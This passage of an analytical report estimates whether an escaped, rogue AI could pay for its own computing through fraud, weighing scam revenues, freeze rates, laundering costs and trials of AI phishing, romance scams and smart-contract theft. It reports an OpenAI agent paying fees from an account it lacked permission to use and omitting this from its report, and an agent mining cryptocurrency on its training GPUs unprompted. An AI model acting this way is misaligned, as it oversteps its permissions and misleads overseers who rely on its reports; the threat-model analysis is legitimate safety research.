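Larger scams may be more likely to buy AI tools because they have more money and staff. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 900 small scams take in $400,000 each, 100 large ones take in $5 million each, and AI tools have no effect on income. If half the large scams and 5% of the small ones buy the tools, the buyers are 50 large scams and 45 small ones. Their mean income is about $2.8 million, compared with about $654,000 for the rest. Buyers therefore take in 4.3 times as much on average, close to the gap that Chainalysis found.

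Another comparison in the testimony suggests that selection on this scale is realistic. Scams that used phishing kits, ready-made packages for setting up fake websites, were 688 times as effective in dollar terms as regular scams. Those that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times as effective. The average payment to kit users was only four times as large, so they would have received about 172 times as many payments.

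Some of these kits probably cost less than $500. If a kit could multiply any scammer's income by 688, almost every scammer would buy one, leaving few regular scams for comparison. It is much more likely that kit buyers are mostly organised groups, while many of the regular scams are small or short-lived. Differences in size could also easily produce the gap of 4.5 for AI tools, which is far smaller than the gaps of 688 and 238.

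The sellers' income also suggests that tools don't explain why a few scammers earn so much more than the rest. Lighthouse, a seller of phishing kits, took in a little over $1.5 million in three years from more than 7,000 payments, or about $214 each. Google alleges in a lawsuit that the scheme connected to those kits took $1 billion over three years. The low price doesn't prove that the kits were useless, since competition between sellers can keep a useful product cheap. But any scammer can buy one for a few hundred dollars, so the kits don't set the highest earners apart.

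Chainalysis's *2025 Crypto Crime Report* compares payments to AI sellers on Huione Guarantee with the income of five major pig-butchering scams. When the sellers received more, the scams' income rose 2 to 11 days later. One buyer received scam proceeds three days after paying for AI software. Pig-butchering is slow, so much of the money that arrived within days probably came from people the scammers were already cultivating. The scammers may have bought the software because they were about to ask those people for money, so the timing doesn't prove that the tools worked quickly.

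The rest of the cycle supports the selection explanation more directly. Payments to the AI sellers rose again 20 to 27 days after the scams' income did, and Chainalysis concludes that scammers were probably reinvesting their proceeds. So high income leads to AI purchases, whether or not they also raise income.

The tracing process could also exaggerate the gap. If Chainalysis had identified more of one scam's wallets than of an identical scam's, it would attribute more revenue to the first and be more likely to notice a payment to an AI seller. Age has a similar effect on the mean revenue per operation, because an older scam has had more time both to earn money and to buy from an AI seller. Revenue per day should be less sensitive to age.

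The comparison could also understate any increase in income from AI. Many scammers buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels, which Chainalysis can't see, so their scams are counted in the "other" group. This problem is probably getting worse. *AI Tools Increasingly Being Leveraged to Enable Crypto Crime* (Faridi, 2026) reports that TRM Labs, another tracing firm, scores AI use in cryptocurrency crime at 54 out of 100 in 2026, up from about 28 in 2024. Burns Koven expects virtually all scams to use AI to some degree before long. If so, the comparison would mostly separate scammers who pay for their tools in cryptocurrency from those who pay in other ways.

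A better test would measure each scam's income before its first AI purchase and again some months after, then compare the change with that in scams of similar size that hadn't yet bought any AI. The testimony includes no such comparison, so its figures are compatible with AI providing a substantial benefit or almost none.

### A mean and a median that don't fit together

The mean revenue per scam and the median daily revenue can't be used together to estimate how long a scam lasts, because the mean is the total revenue divided by the number of scams, whereas the median describes only the scam in the middle of the ranking. Dividing the mean of $3.2 million by the median of $4,838 a day would give a lifetime of 661 days for AI-linked scams, and the same calculation would give 1,388 days for the other scams.

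Suppose five scams each last 100 days and bring in $100, $300, $500, $1,000 and $50,000 a day. The median is $500 a day. Together the scams bring in $5.19 million, so the mean total per scam is $1.038 million. Dividing that mean by the median daily income gives 2,076 days, although every scam lasted 100. The result is too high because the fifth scam raises the mean without changing the median.

Dividing the median daily revenue by the average number of daily transfers fails in the same way, so it doesn't show that AI-linked scams and other scams receive payments of the same size. It gives $138 per transfer for AI-linked scams and $133 for the others, while Chainalysis puts the average scam payment in 2025 at $2,764, about 20 times as much.

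A few very large earners would produce the mismatch between the mean and the median. In Griffin and Mei's sample, the median address was active for 79 days. An operation that lasted that long and earned the median daily revenue would bring in about $382,000 if it was AI-linked and $41,000 if it wasn't. The mean totals are about 8 and 18 times as high. Operations probably outlive their individual addresses, which would narrow the gap. But a scam with the median daily revenue would have to last nearly two years to reach the mean if it was AI-linked, and nearly four if it wasn't.

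### A few very large earners

Griffin and Mei's address data show the same skew directly. The Ethereum addresses that victims reported received a mean of $1.9 million and a median of $325,000, and a quarter received less than $55,000. Among the deposit addresses where the money ended up, the 100 largest took $19.6 billion, about a fifth of the $94.6 billion total, and two took more than $1 billion each. Income is probably even more concentrated among gangs than among addresses, since a large gang can use many addresses. This is hard to check because more than 99% of the study's addresses belong to one connected network. Griffin and Mei think that several gangs share the same service providers.

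High-yield schemes can be just as large. Smart Business Corp, a decade-old Ponzi scheme that mainly targets Spanish speakers, has received $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency. That is more than 2,000 times the mean for scams without an AI link. Even if 2,000 other scams took nothing, adding one scheme of this size would bring the mean to about $750,000.

Part of the skew comes from how much victims' losses vary. Griffin and Mei cite a survey of 550 pig-butchering victims that found an average American loss of about $211,000 and a median of $100,000. Fortune (2024) reported that prosecutors charged a Kansas banker with embezzling $47.1 million from his bank in connection with one of these scams. If all of that reached the scammers, they received as much from him as from 471 victims who each lost the median amount. Two equally skilled scammers could therefore earn very different amounts in a year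 because one of them happened to meet such a victim.

Like the averages from FBI complaints, these medians leave out most failures. A scam enters Chainalysis' data only if someone has paid it and the company has identified it, so $518 a day is the median for scams that had already made some money. Griffin and Mei's data give a hint of how many failures are missing. They collected 18,165 distinct addresses and discarded 7,965 (44%) because they had never been active. Some of those were typing errors in victims' reports, but others came from fake investment sites that had taken no money through those addresses.

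## Deepfake thefts, and what thieves keep

Individual cases provide details that are mostly missing from blockchain data on thousands of scams. The best-known case began in Hong Kong in January 2024, when a finance employee at the British engineering firm Arup received a message that seemed to come from the firm's chief financial officer. Fortune (2024) reports that the employee was suspicious at first, but put his doubts aside after a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. A police officer quoted by Hong Kong Free Press (2024) said everyone else on the call was fake. The employee sent the thieves HK$200 million, about $25.6 million, in 15 transfers.

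The money went to five bank accounts over about a week, according to the South China Morning Post. On average, each transfer moved $1.7 million and each account received $5.1 million. The police learned of the theft on January 29, after all the money had gone, and had arrested nobody a week later. It is unclear how much was recovered. Arup said in a statement quoted by Dezeen that the theft had not affected its financial stability, but that could be true of a firm with more than 18,000 employees even if it had recovered nothing.

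The $25.6 million stolen from Arup would keep the eight-GPU reference server running for more than a century, at an estimated full cost of $240,000 a year. But people know about the theft because it was so large and because it worked, so it is a bad guide to what a thief can expect from trying. That makes it weaker evidence for the sufficiency claim than its size suggests.

### Larger thefts, and some that failed

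A bigger case became public in November 2026, when the US Department of Justice (2026) announced charges against three men over the alleged theft of about $129 million from companies around the world, in *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence*. The "super intelligence" was software that imitated the voices and faces of chief executives and lawyers. Police in Spain and the United Kingdom had arrested the men between June and September, and American requests for extradition were pending. No court has convicted any of the men on these charges, and one man's lawyers deny the charges (Heaton, 2026, *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer*).

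*CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI* (Greig, 2026) lists alleged losses at six of the companies. They range from $2.6 million at a Rhode Island bank to $11.5 million at a British technology company, and add up to about $31.8 million, a quarter of the total.

People did much of the work. One of the men mainly impersonated the lawyers and had a handwritten script for it, according to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026). Another allegedly ran the money laundering. AI let the callers imitate other people's voices and sometimes their faces, which is a much smaller job than running the fraud.

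The same scheme failed at a New York investment firm in October 2024. Edelson (2026) reports in *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* that the thieves completely deceived an employee, who authorised a payment of $2.85 million, but the firm's operations department stopped it at the last moment. Heaton, a consultant who advises firms on such matters, argues that these frauds succeed where a convincing voice is enough to authorise a payment. If that is right, a better fake would help thieves less than one might think, because the second approver never hears it.

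*Italy's top bank hit by an AI messaging scam* (Fadilpašić, September 2026) reports a loss of nearly €100 million in a case where a bank chairman believed he was talking to a lawyer. That is several times the $25.6 million stolen from Arup, but both figures are what the victims lost, and the thieves may have kept far less.

Some thefts fail even after the victim has sent the money. In August 2025, according to the FBI, home buyers followed an email that seemed to come from their lawyers and wired more than $449,000 to a thief's account. When the FBI contacted the receiving bank, the full amount was on hold. The Oregon city government recovered its $6 million because the receiving bank already knew about the account from the Missouri case and queried the payment. Even a convincing deepfake can't get money out of a frozen account, though the FBI mentions no deepfake in either case.

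### The attempts nobody counts

Companies seldom report the fraud attempts they detect, and thieves don't publish their failures. Nearly every known case is therefore a success or a near miss, and the average income per attempt is unknown.

The $129 million case gives a rare hint of what an average attempt earns. According to ABC News, the indictment alleges that the men targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half. They took about $64,500 per company targeted if "thousands" means 2,000, or about $14,300 if it means 9,000. The six losses that Greig lists average $5.3 million, so relying on those alone would overstate the value of an attempt by a factor of roughly 80 to 370.

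The number of successes must also have been small. If the other victims lost similar amounts, there were about 24 victims in total, or 1.2% of 2,000 targets. At that rate, a thief who tried 100 companies would have about a 30% chance of getting nothing. The real success rate could be higher, since press reports tend to cover large losses and many other victims may have lost less.

Even $14,300 per target would be a very good return on an email and a few phone calls, but the figure comes from a gang that prosecutors pursued across several countries, presumably because it had stolen so much. A gang that targeted 2,000 companies and stole $200,000 probably would not appear in the news. "Targeted" could also mean anything from one ignored email to a week of calls, so it is hard to say what each attempt cost.

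An older case, from before convincing deepfakes, lets us compare amounts instead of companies. ALTA's *Massive International Fraud and Money Laundering Conspiracy* (2019), from the American title insurers' association, describes an indictment that accused two men of involvement in schemes that took at least $6 million. The overall conspiracy allegedly tried to steal at least $40 million more. If the two sums describe the same operation, it got about 13% of the money it went after. Both sums are minimums, and the $40 million may cover more people than the $6 million does, so the percentage is rough.

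British banks publish figures that come closer to counting failed thefts, though for a different kind of fraud. UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade body, reports that thieves took £703.4 million in 2025 through payments that customers had not authorised, such as purchases with stolen card details, and that the industry prevented another £1.68 billion. Thieves therefore got about 30% of the money they tried to take. The share is probably higher in BEC and pig-butchering. Banks can often recognise a payment the customer didn't make, but they have more trouble when the customer believes the thief and insists on paying, as usually happens in those frauds.

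The same figures show that an ordinary successful fraud is small. UK Finance counted 248,070 cases in 2025 in which victims sent the money themselves, with losses of £576.4 million, or about £2,300 per case. Investment frauds averaged about £14,900. For the first half of 2026, Heaton cites a UK Finance total of £3.3 million for "CEO fraud", the category that covers fake bosses. Losses had more than doubled, and the average per case was the highest of any type of scam. The British technology company in the American case allegedly lost more than twice what all the CEO fraud victims in that half-year lost together, though it may have lost the money in another period or paid it from accounts outside the British count.

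### How much the authorities freeze

After a payment goes through, the thief has to move the money before someone blocks the account. In 2025, the FBI recovery team handled 3,900 incidents in which thieves tried to take a total of $1.164 billion, and it got banks to freeze $679 million of that.

| FBI freeze requests, 2025 | Incidents | Amount at stake | Frozen | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
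| Transfers to American accounts | 3,574 | $833 million | $507 million | 61% |
| Transfers abroad | 326 | $331 million | $172 million | 52% |
| All | 3,900 | $1,164 million | $679 million | 58% |

The domestic amount at stake comes from IC3, and the amount abroad is the total minus the domestic part.

The 58% freeze rate applies only to cases the team took on. If it held for all BEC, the crime would be much less profitable than the loss figures suggest. Because speed matters so much, the victims in these cases probably noticed early. The cases are also larger, averaging $298,000 compared with $123,000 for all reported BEC. IC3 received 24,768 BEC complaints in 2025, so even if all 3,900 incidents had been BEC, the team would have acted on only about 16% of complaints.

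If all $679 million the team froze came from BEC, the freezes blocked 22% of the $3.05 billion that BEC victims reported losing and left thieves with 78%. The true share blocked must be smaller, because the FBI notes a rise in requests that concern fake technical support and hijacked bank accounts. But banks also recall some payments without the FBI's help, which reduces what thieves keep. IC3's loss figures may leave out some money that victims got back, which would make the comparison less certain.

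For cryptocurrency investment fraud, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 9%. The real figure is probably a small fraction of that, because victims can take months to realise they have lost anything. Early warnings do more good. The FBI estimates that the 3,780 victims it contacted in 2025 kept almost $226 million that they would otherwise have sent. These warnings reduce scammers' future income but don't recover the money they already have.

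Burns Koven argues that cryptocurrency should put fraudsters at a disadvantage, because investigators can trace it and freeze many of the assets, but that governments and companies react slowly and separately. So fraudsters keep some of the money because the response is badly organised, and they could keep less if it improved.

In 2025, British banks reimbursed victims for £354.3 million of the payments that thieves had tricked them into making. That is 61% of losses, which by coincidence is the same percentage as the FBI's domestic freezes. But the refunds take nothing away from the thieves, and UK Finance stresses that the stolen money still ends up with organised crime, so the 61% is not a recovery rate and doesn't show that British fraudsters keep only 39%.

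### What launderers take

Even if stolen money isn't frozen, the thief usually has to pay people to receive and move it. Court cases show that these people handle large sums, but contain much less information about what they charge.

One defendant in the $129 million case allegedly called himself the best money launderer in the world. Edelson reports that he claimed to have started in 1994 and to have laundered more than $400 million in the previous three years, or about $133 million a year. Greig reports the $400 million as his total since 1994, or about $12.5 million a year. Both figures rest on the defendant's own alleged claims. Neither Edelson nor Greig reports what fee he charged, and ABC News reports only that the money eventually went to the three men and others involved.

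The people who provide bank accounts, known as money mules, don't always take a cut. The account holder in the FBI's Missouri case was also the victim of a scam. A mule like that may take no commission, but the thieves have to deceive a second person, who may become suspicious. They may also lose all the money sent to the account if someone reports it, as happened with the $6 million from Oregon.

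These cases don't establish what mules and launderers typically charge. If together they took between 10% and 40%, a deliberately wide range that I have assumed, a thief with $100,000 left after freezes would keep between $60,000 and $90,000. That uncertainty is small compared with the uncertainty about how many attempts it took to get the $100,000.

### Compounds, captives and a very large seizure

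Pig-butchering costs more to run than BEC because someone, often a trafficked worker, has to talk to each victim for weeks. Burns Koven cites an estimate that hundreds of thousands of trafficked people work in the scam compounds.

That estimate allows a crude calculation of revenue per worker. If 200,000 workers generated all of the $14 billion in scam receipts that Chainalysis has identified for 2025, each brought in $70,000 a year, or about $190 a day. With Griffin and Mei's much higher average for pig-butchering, $27.8 billion a year, it would be about $380 a day. If there are more than 200,000 workers, each brought in less. Many cryptocurrency scams have nothing to do with the compounds, and the compounds may take in money that never moves on a blockchain, so either figure could easily be off by a factor of two.

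A compound's spending per worker is harder to find out. Compounds don't have to pay a market wage, but captives and premises still cost money. A compound's profit margin can't be reliably estimated without a figure for these costs.

Operators can also lose money years after stealing it. The American and British governments have imposed sanctions on Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate that American authorities accuse of running scam compounds. In October 2025 American prosecutors moved to take about 127,000 bitcoin, then worth some $15 billion, that they linked to the group's chairman. That is more than the total Chainalysis has traced to cryptocurrency scams in 2025, so it can hardly be one year's profit from one group's scams. The value of a seizure reflects savings built up over years, plus any rise in the bitcoin's price since the owner acquired it.

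Seizures on this scale hurt thieves who save their proceeds. A rogue AI that immediately spent its income on processors would have little left to seize, but it would also have no reserves to cover its expenses in a bad month. That would be a serious weakness if its income came from rare large thefts.

Closing one criminal business seems to do less lasting damage. The marketplace for scammers effectively closed after the US Treasury cut off Huione, the company behind it, from the American financial system. Its sellers moved to other platforms and mostly carried on, according to Burns Koven.

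### How much of a loss is left

The figures are enough to estimate a rough range for BEC, but very little for anything else. The last column assumes the fee is 10% to 40%.

| Type of fraud | Left after FBI freezes | Basis | Left after freezes and an assumed fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers that the FBI team acts on | 42% | The team froze 58% of the money in its 3,900 incidents | 25% to 38% |
| All reported BEC | 78% to nearly 100% | All frozen money set against reported BEC losses | 47% to 90% |
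| Cryptocurrency investment fraud | 91% to nearly 100% | All frozen money set against reported losses | No defensible figure, because labour and premises are unknown |
| Deepfake calls to companies | No separate figure | A few cases, with recovery mostly unknown | No defensible figure |

For BEC, that means thieves keep about 25% to 90% of the reported loss, before paying for their own labour and equipment. On the average reported loss of $123,000, they keep between $31,000 and $111,000. The lower end assumes that every theft turns out like the cases the FBI team handles, and the upper end assumes that almost no money is frozen. The average share is probably in the upper half of the range, since most thefts never reach the team. Thieves may keep a smaller share of the largest thefts, because victims and banks try harder to stop them.

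### The bills an AI would avoid, and the ones it wouldn't

An AI would need no building, guards or food. In pig-butchering, at least, its saving on wages would be smaller than one might expect, because its competitors use captives. By the earlier estimates, an agent costs about $18 a day if it buys tokens for a large open-weight model, or $33 if it is one of 20 sharing the reference server. A compound might keep a captive for a similar amount, though that is a guess. The agent's main advantages are that it doesn't sleep, never tries to escape and can hold several conversations at once.

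A rogue AI also has no partners to share the money with. The three men in the $129 million case, and anyone else who took a share, presumably wanted much more than their expenses. An AI that only had to cover its running costs could accept thefts too small to interest a gang. The Spanish police couldn't arrest it, but a hosting company could shut it down without an extradition request.

The AI would still lose money to freezes and failed attempts, as other thieves do, and it could have more trouble collecting the money. The Arup thieves needed five bank accounts, and a human who lent an AI an account could keep the money. Cryptocurrency scams can work without bank accounts, but the AI would then have to find a hosting company that accepts cryptocurrency or someone who will exchange it.

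Criminals have the same difficulty trusting each other. They have partly solved it with marketplaces that, as Burns Koven describes, hold payments in escrow and publish reviews of sellers, which makes dealing with strangers less risky. An AI might benefit from these too. But a gang that brings a launderer money every week has some hold over the launderer, and it can threaten people who cheat it. A new customer with no reputation and no friends has to take the terms on offer, and an AI might find very few people willing to deal with it. If the only willing launderer took 90%, the AI would keep about $5,200 from an average BEC theft at the FBI team's usual freeze rate, enough to run the reference server for eight days.

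## Trials in which AI does the earning

The gangs described so far bought AI tools and did most of the work themselves. Researchers have also tested how well an AI can do the work itself, though they don't let it take people's savings. To sustain itself through fraud, an AI would have to find victims who pay, keep the money, and spend it on computing. Every trial and incident below leaves out at least one of these steps.

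| Trial or incident | Finding victims | Holding the money | Buying computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised phishing emails, 2024 | Researchers recruited them | No money involved | Not tested |
| Week-long online friendships, 2025 | Researchers recruited them | No money involved | Not tested |
| Simulated thefts from blockchain programs, 2025–26 | Researchers chose most of the targets | Simulated money only | Not tested |
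| AI-written blog posts | No victims, since a platform paid for the posts | Unclear who controlled the account | Unclear |
| OpenAI agent and the crypto wallet, 2026 | The AI found the wallet | Worthless test money, spent from the owner's wallet | It paid network fees, not for computing |
| Cryptocurrency mining by an experimental agent | No victim except the owner of the processors | Unclear | It used processors it already had |

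### Phishing emails at five cents each

Spear phishing means sending someone a deceptive email tailored to them. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that randomly assigned 101 volunteers to four groups. The volunteers, recruited mainly at universities, thought they had signed up for targeted marketing. The link was clicked by 12% of those sent an ordinary spam message, 54% of those sent emails by human experts, 54% of those sent emails that an AI researched and wrote by itself, and 56% of those sent AI emails that a person could correct.

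With about 25 people in each group, the AI's true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 71%, so the study doesn't show whether the AI or the experts were better. Their tasks also differed, since the experts wrote one email for their whole group and the AI wrote a separate one for each person.

The difference in cost is much clearer. Each AI email cost about five cents, or nine cents per click, while a person needed about 34 minutes to do the same research and writing for one target.

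A click isn't income, though, and nobody in the study lost any money. Heiding and colleagues estimate the income with a simple model:

income per email = click rate × share of clicks that lead to a payment × size of the payment

Their middle estimate is 0.538 × 0.0235 × $136, or $1.72 per email. At that rate, an AI on the eight-GPU reference server would need to send about 390 emails a day to cover the server's estimated cost of $660 a day. It would need about 1,540 with their lowest estimate of the share of clicks that lead to payment, and about 114 with their highest.

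Only the click rate comes from the experiment, so these numbers are weak evidence that an AI could easily support itself. The $136 is an industry estimate. The share of clicks that lead to a payment comes from legitimate marketing, where it ranges from 0.6% for real estate to 7.9% for food and drink. People who visit a grocery site probably already intend to buy groceries, so there is little reason to expect phishing victims to pay at a similar rate. If the true share were a hundredth of the middle estimate, each email would bring in less than two cents and lose money. The study's claim that AI makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable relies on the same assumptions and leaves out the work of turning a click into cash.

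Today's models would probably write better phishing emails than those of 2024, but recipients can also use AI to detect them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models in the study, recognised 97% of 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of 18 genuine ones. Eighteen genuine emails are too few to show that such a filter would be usable. A filter that wrongly flagged 5% of genuine mail, too many for most offices, would still have a 40% chance of flagging none of the 18.

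For *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), researchers showed people AI-written and real phishing emails and asked how suspicious they looked, so the experiment doesn't provide a newer click rate. Ethical problems kept them from testing the emails on the people they were written for.

### A week of friendship

Pig-butchering requires a much longer deception. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) asked 22 volunteers to chat with two strangers for at least 15 minutes each a day for seven days. One stranger was a person with six hours of training in how scammers build trust. The other was an AI, but the volunteers believed both were human. On the last day, each stranger tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of volunteers (about ten people) and the humans with 18% (about four).

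The volunteers also said they trusted the AI more, and they sent it 70 to 80% of their messages. One called its company "almost addictive". When the researchers revealed that one of the partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified it, but few had stayed suspicious during the week.

Ten installs against four is weak evidence that the AI was more persuasive. If the two partners were equally persuasive, a gap at least that large would appear by chance between 3% and 18% of the time, depending on how many volunteers installed both apps. The AI also recommended a productivity app while the humans recommended a puzzle game, so some volunteers may simply have preferred the productivity app. The human partners did this as part of their university jobs and had none of the practice that real scammers have.

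The AI ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are now old, and a current model might well do better. But the experiment skipped the start of the scam, when most people ignore a stranger's message, and ended by asking people to install an app rather than send money. A person who installs an app to please a friend may still refuse to send that friend $100,000.

Gressel and colleagues also estimate that 87% of scam labour consists of conversations that an AI could take over. The figure comes from a division of about 300 people at a scam company in Myanmar. About 260 of them found targets and won their trust by text message. The other 40 or so persuaded victims to pay, laundered the proceeds, ran the technology and managed the staff. A gang that automated the 260 jobs would still have the other 40 people to do the rest, but a rogue AI would not.

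Interviews with 145 insiders, most of them trafficking survivors, suggest that the last stage of a scam, taking the money, is the hardest to automate. They consistently said that workers hand the victim over to senior specialists at that point, because a mistake could waste weeks of work. None reported a scam that AI ran from start to finish, but all 34 people interviewed about AI in late 2024 or later said they used ChatGPT every day.

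The study doesn't report a cost per target, but insiders said that trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a commercial model. We can check whether that is plausible by estimating how many tokens an AI would use. An AI that sends a victim 100 short replies a day and rereads 5,000 tokens of instructions and history before each one would process about half a million tokens a day.

| Cost of the conversation | Qwen3.5 397B | Frontier model at $5 per million tokens |
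|---|---|---|
| One victim, one day | $0.28 | $2.50 |
| One victim, 60 days | $17 | $150 |
| 24 victims, one day | $7 | $60 |

A worker in a compound handles dozens of conversations at once, so the last row shows roughly what it would cost to replace one worker. The insiders could easily be right if that cost is $60 a day, but they are probably wrong if it is $7, unless the cheaper model is also much worse at the job.

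These costs matter little for a rogue AI. The median American victim in the survey that Griffin and Mei cite lost $100,000, which would pay for nearly 6,000 60-day conversations with the cheaper model. Even if only one conversation in a thousand ended in a payment of that size, the AI would cover the cost of all the conversations several times over, provided it could collect the money, but nobody has tested whether it could.

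An AI that buys its tokens from a company must also keep the company from noticing the fraud. The researchers ran 250 invented romance-scam conversations through safety filters from OpenAI, Google and Meta, which correctly identified none of them. The conversations covered only the friendly early stages, when each message looks harmless on its own. A filter that checked weeks of messages together might do better.

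### Robbing blockchain programs

Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer cryptocurrency automatically. A flaw in one can let a thief withdraw other people's money straight into a wallet, without a bank account or an accomplice. This is hacking, not fraud, because no person has to be deceived. Even a very profitable AI hacker would therefore show only that an AI could pay its bills by crime, and wouldn't prove the sufficiency claim. Researchers have the best data on income and running costs for this kind of theft.

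In a project by Anthropic and the research training programme MATS, published in December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested ten models on copies of 405 smart contracts that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025. Together, the models robbed 207 of the copies and took a simulated $550 million. Because the models might have read about some of the real thefts in training, the researchers also calculated a total for only the contracts robbed after the models' training data ended. That total was $4.6 million, 92% of it from two contracts.

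None of this is profit, because the researchers had picked contracts they knew to be vulnerable, and a thief would have to find them. The researchers then tested 2,849 recently created contracts with no known flaws. GPT-5 found two it could rob, for a total of $3,694. Running it cost $3,476, leaving a profit of $218, or $109 per theft.

The contracts had appeared on one blockchain over six months. If new flaws kept appearing at that rate, the AI would take in about $20 a day and keep a little over $1 after paying for its tokens. The takings from the whole search would pay for the reference server for less than six days. Timing matters a great deal, because one of the two contracts had held more money earlier in the year and could have yielded nearly $19,000 at its peak.

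Four days after the AI found one of the flaws, a real thief used it to take about $1,000. A well-meaning hacker emptied the other contract and returned the money to its owners. A rogue AI would have to get to the money before both thieves and well-meaning hackers, more of whom will have good AI models every year.

Newer models appear to earn far more. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 12 contracts that thieves had robbed in 2026, and it robbed all of them for a simulated $35 million. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 took $57.4 million in tests based on 200 past thefts, at a cost of $2.39 per case. DeepSeek V4 Pro took $44.7 million at 37 cents per case.

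For every dollar of running cost, GPT-5.5 therefore brought in about $120,000, while GPT-5 brought in $1.06 from the new contracts. Better models explain some of the difference, but the main reason is surely that the researchers told GPT-5.5 which contract had a flaw, what kind of flaw it was, and which part of the program contained it. They also set the blockchain to a moment when the money was still there.

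*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) tested five agents on 22 real thefts that had happened after the models' release. In a separate detection test, the best agent recognised 65% of the flaws, but none of the 110 attempts at theft made a profit. Agents had succeeded 72% of the time on an older set of selected problems.

| Test | What the agent knew | Simulated takings |
|---|---|---|
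| Xiao and colleagues, 2,849 new contracts | Nothing about any flaw | $3,694 |
| Peng and colleagues, 22 thefts from 2026 | That there was a contract to rob, with no hints | $0 |
| Cheng and colleagues, 12 thefts from 2026 | Which contract to rob | $35 million |
| Huang and colleagues, 200 past thefts | Which contract, and the type and place of the flaw | $57.4 million |

Both tests used real thefts from 2026, but differences in how they were run may explain why one yielded $0 and the other $35 million. The $0 test took place in February and March, with weaker models than Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview also got eight tries at each contract, and only the best one counted. Starting funds may have mattered too. In the original version of the Anthropic test, each agent started with a million units of cryptocurrency, worth at least hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas Peng and colleagues required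 their agents to obtain the funds for the attack themselves. Some thefts need almost no capital, but a rogue AI that had just escaped would be in a position much closer to that of Peng and colleagues' agents.

Cheng and colleagues calculate that simulated takings have recently doubled every 0.7 months. Seven months at that pace would turn $35 million into about $36 billion. Smart contracts for financial services hold tens of billions of dollars in all, so the trend can't continue for long. The trend also depends on which contracts real thieves happened to rob, because one large theft can make up most of the total.

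Repeating the search through new contracts with a late-2026 model would settle the matter, and would cost only a few thousand dollars at GPT-5's rates. The model would find flaws that GPT-5 missed and probably waste less money on sound contracts. But defenders and thieves would already have been using similar models in that market for a year.

### Honest work

An AI that could cover its costs through honest work wouldn't need to commit fraud. Its customers would have no reason to ask a bank to freeze their payments, although it might still have to prove its identity to get paid.

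The Remote Labor Index is a test based on real freelance projects, such as animation and architectural design. Qu and colleagues report that in 2025 even a leading agent successfully completed only 2.5% of the projects. That score is too old to be a good guide to current models, which can often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But it still illustrates that an agent that does 90% of the work on every project may earn nothing, because clients pay for finished jobs.

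Anthropic came to a similar view after an experiment in which an AI ran a business. The idea no longer seemed far-fetched, but a wide gap remained between a capable agent and a completely robust one. Robustness matters more for a rogue AI than for an ordinary firm, because a rogue AI has no owner to put in more money after a bad month.

Blogging may already have covered an AI agent's costs, at least briefly. Qu and colleagues cite a report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, which is at most ten cents a post, or $29 a day. By the earlier estimates, that would have covered the $18 a day for 20 million tokens from a large open-weight model, but not the $51 a day for a machine with one A100. At 20 million tokens a day, the agent could have spent about 70,000 tokens on each post, which is plenty for writing of that quality.

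One week is very little evidence of lasting income, though. A platform that notices thousands of machine-written posts can stop paying for them, and other people can copy the idea until nobody earns much. A self-supporting agent has to keep finding new work as the old work stops paying.

Spending the money may be easier than earning it, at least for an agent that buys model access by the token. Some companies that sell this access already accept cryptocurrency, as do some newer cloud services, so an agent with a crypto wallet could pay for its next request without a bank account. The cheap text-file design benefits most, because an AI that needs its own eight-GPU server has fewer companies to choose from.

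### What AI agents have taken in practice

Outside these experiments, at least two agents have tried to get resources that nobody had offered them. The first was ROME, an experimental agent whose developers had given it GPUs for training. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* reports that, without being told to, ROME used them to mine cryptocurrency, which means doing calculations for a blockchain network in return for payment.

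Mining cryptocurrency is a poor source of income for an AI that pays its own rent. If mining brought in more than the rent on the GPUs, their owners would mine instead of renting them out. It makes sense only on hardware the AI uses without paying, and an AI with access to such hardware already has the processors it needs.

In the second case, on June 26, 2026, an OpenAI agent spent cryptocurrency from an account it didn't own. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* that OpenAI had asked the agent to update a trading app and get it running on Sepolia, a practice version of the Ethereum blockchain. This required small fees, and the agent had neither money nor permission to spend any. After failing to get free practice money, it checked 362 accounts whose passwords were public, found one with enough in it, and paid the fees from that account.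 In its logs, the agent considered whether it had permission and decided that the spending was acceptable because the password was public and the money had no cash value. It left the payment out of its final report.

Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own* confirms that the practice currency is worthless, so the agent stole nothing of monetary value. The same trick would rarely work with real money, because anyone who knew the public password could already have emptied the account.

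The incident is better evidence about motive than about income. The agent took a small amount of money from a stranger because it needed the money to finish a routine job, not because it was trying to get rich or to survive. This is roughly what the thesis of instrumental convergence predicts.

OpenAI discovered the payment on September 25, 91 days after it happened, during an audit of earlier work. The company had complete logs of the agent's actions, while a hosting company or a bank would have had much less information. But nobody had lost anything of value, so nobody had a reason to complain. The owner of a real account would have had a good reason to look sooner.

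## How the two sides compare, and what follows

The reference server, with eight H100 GPUs, costs $526 a day to rent. The median scam with a known link to an AI seller takes in enough to pay for about nine of these servers, and the median scam without such a link takes in almost exactly enough for one. The rent is based on the $2.74 per GPU-hour that EconoTimes reported in October, and the scams' median daily revenues, $4,838 and $518, come from Burns Koven. Other ways of buying computing give very different ratios:

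| What the AI pays for | Cost per day | Number the median AI-linked scam covers | Number the median other scam covers |
|---|---|---|---|
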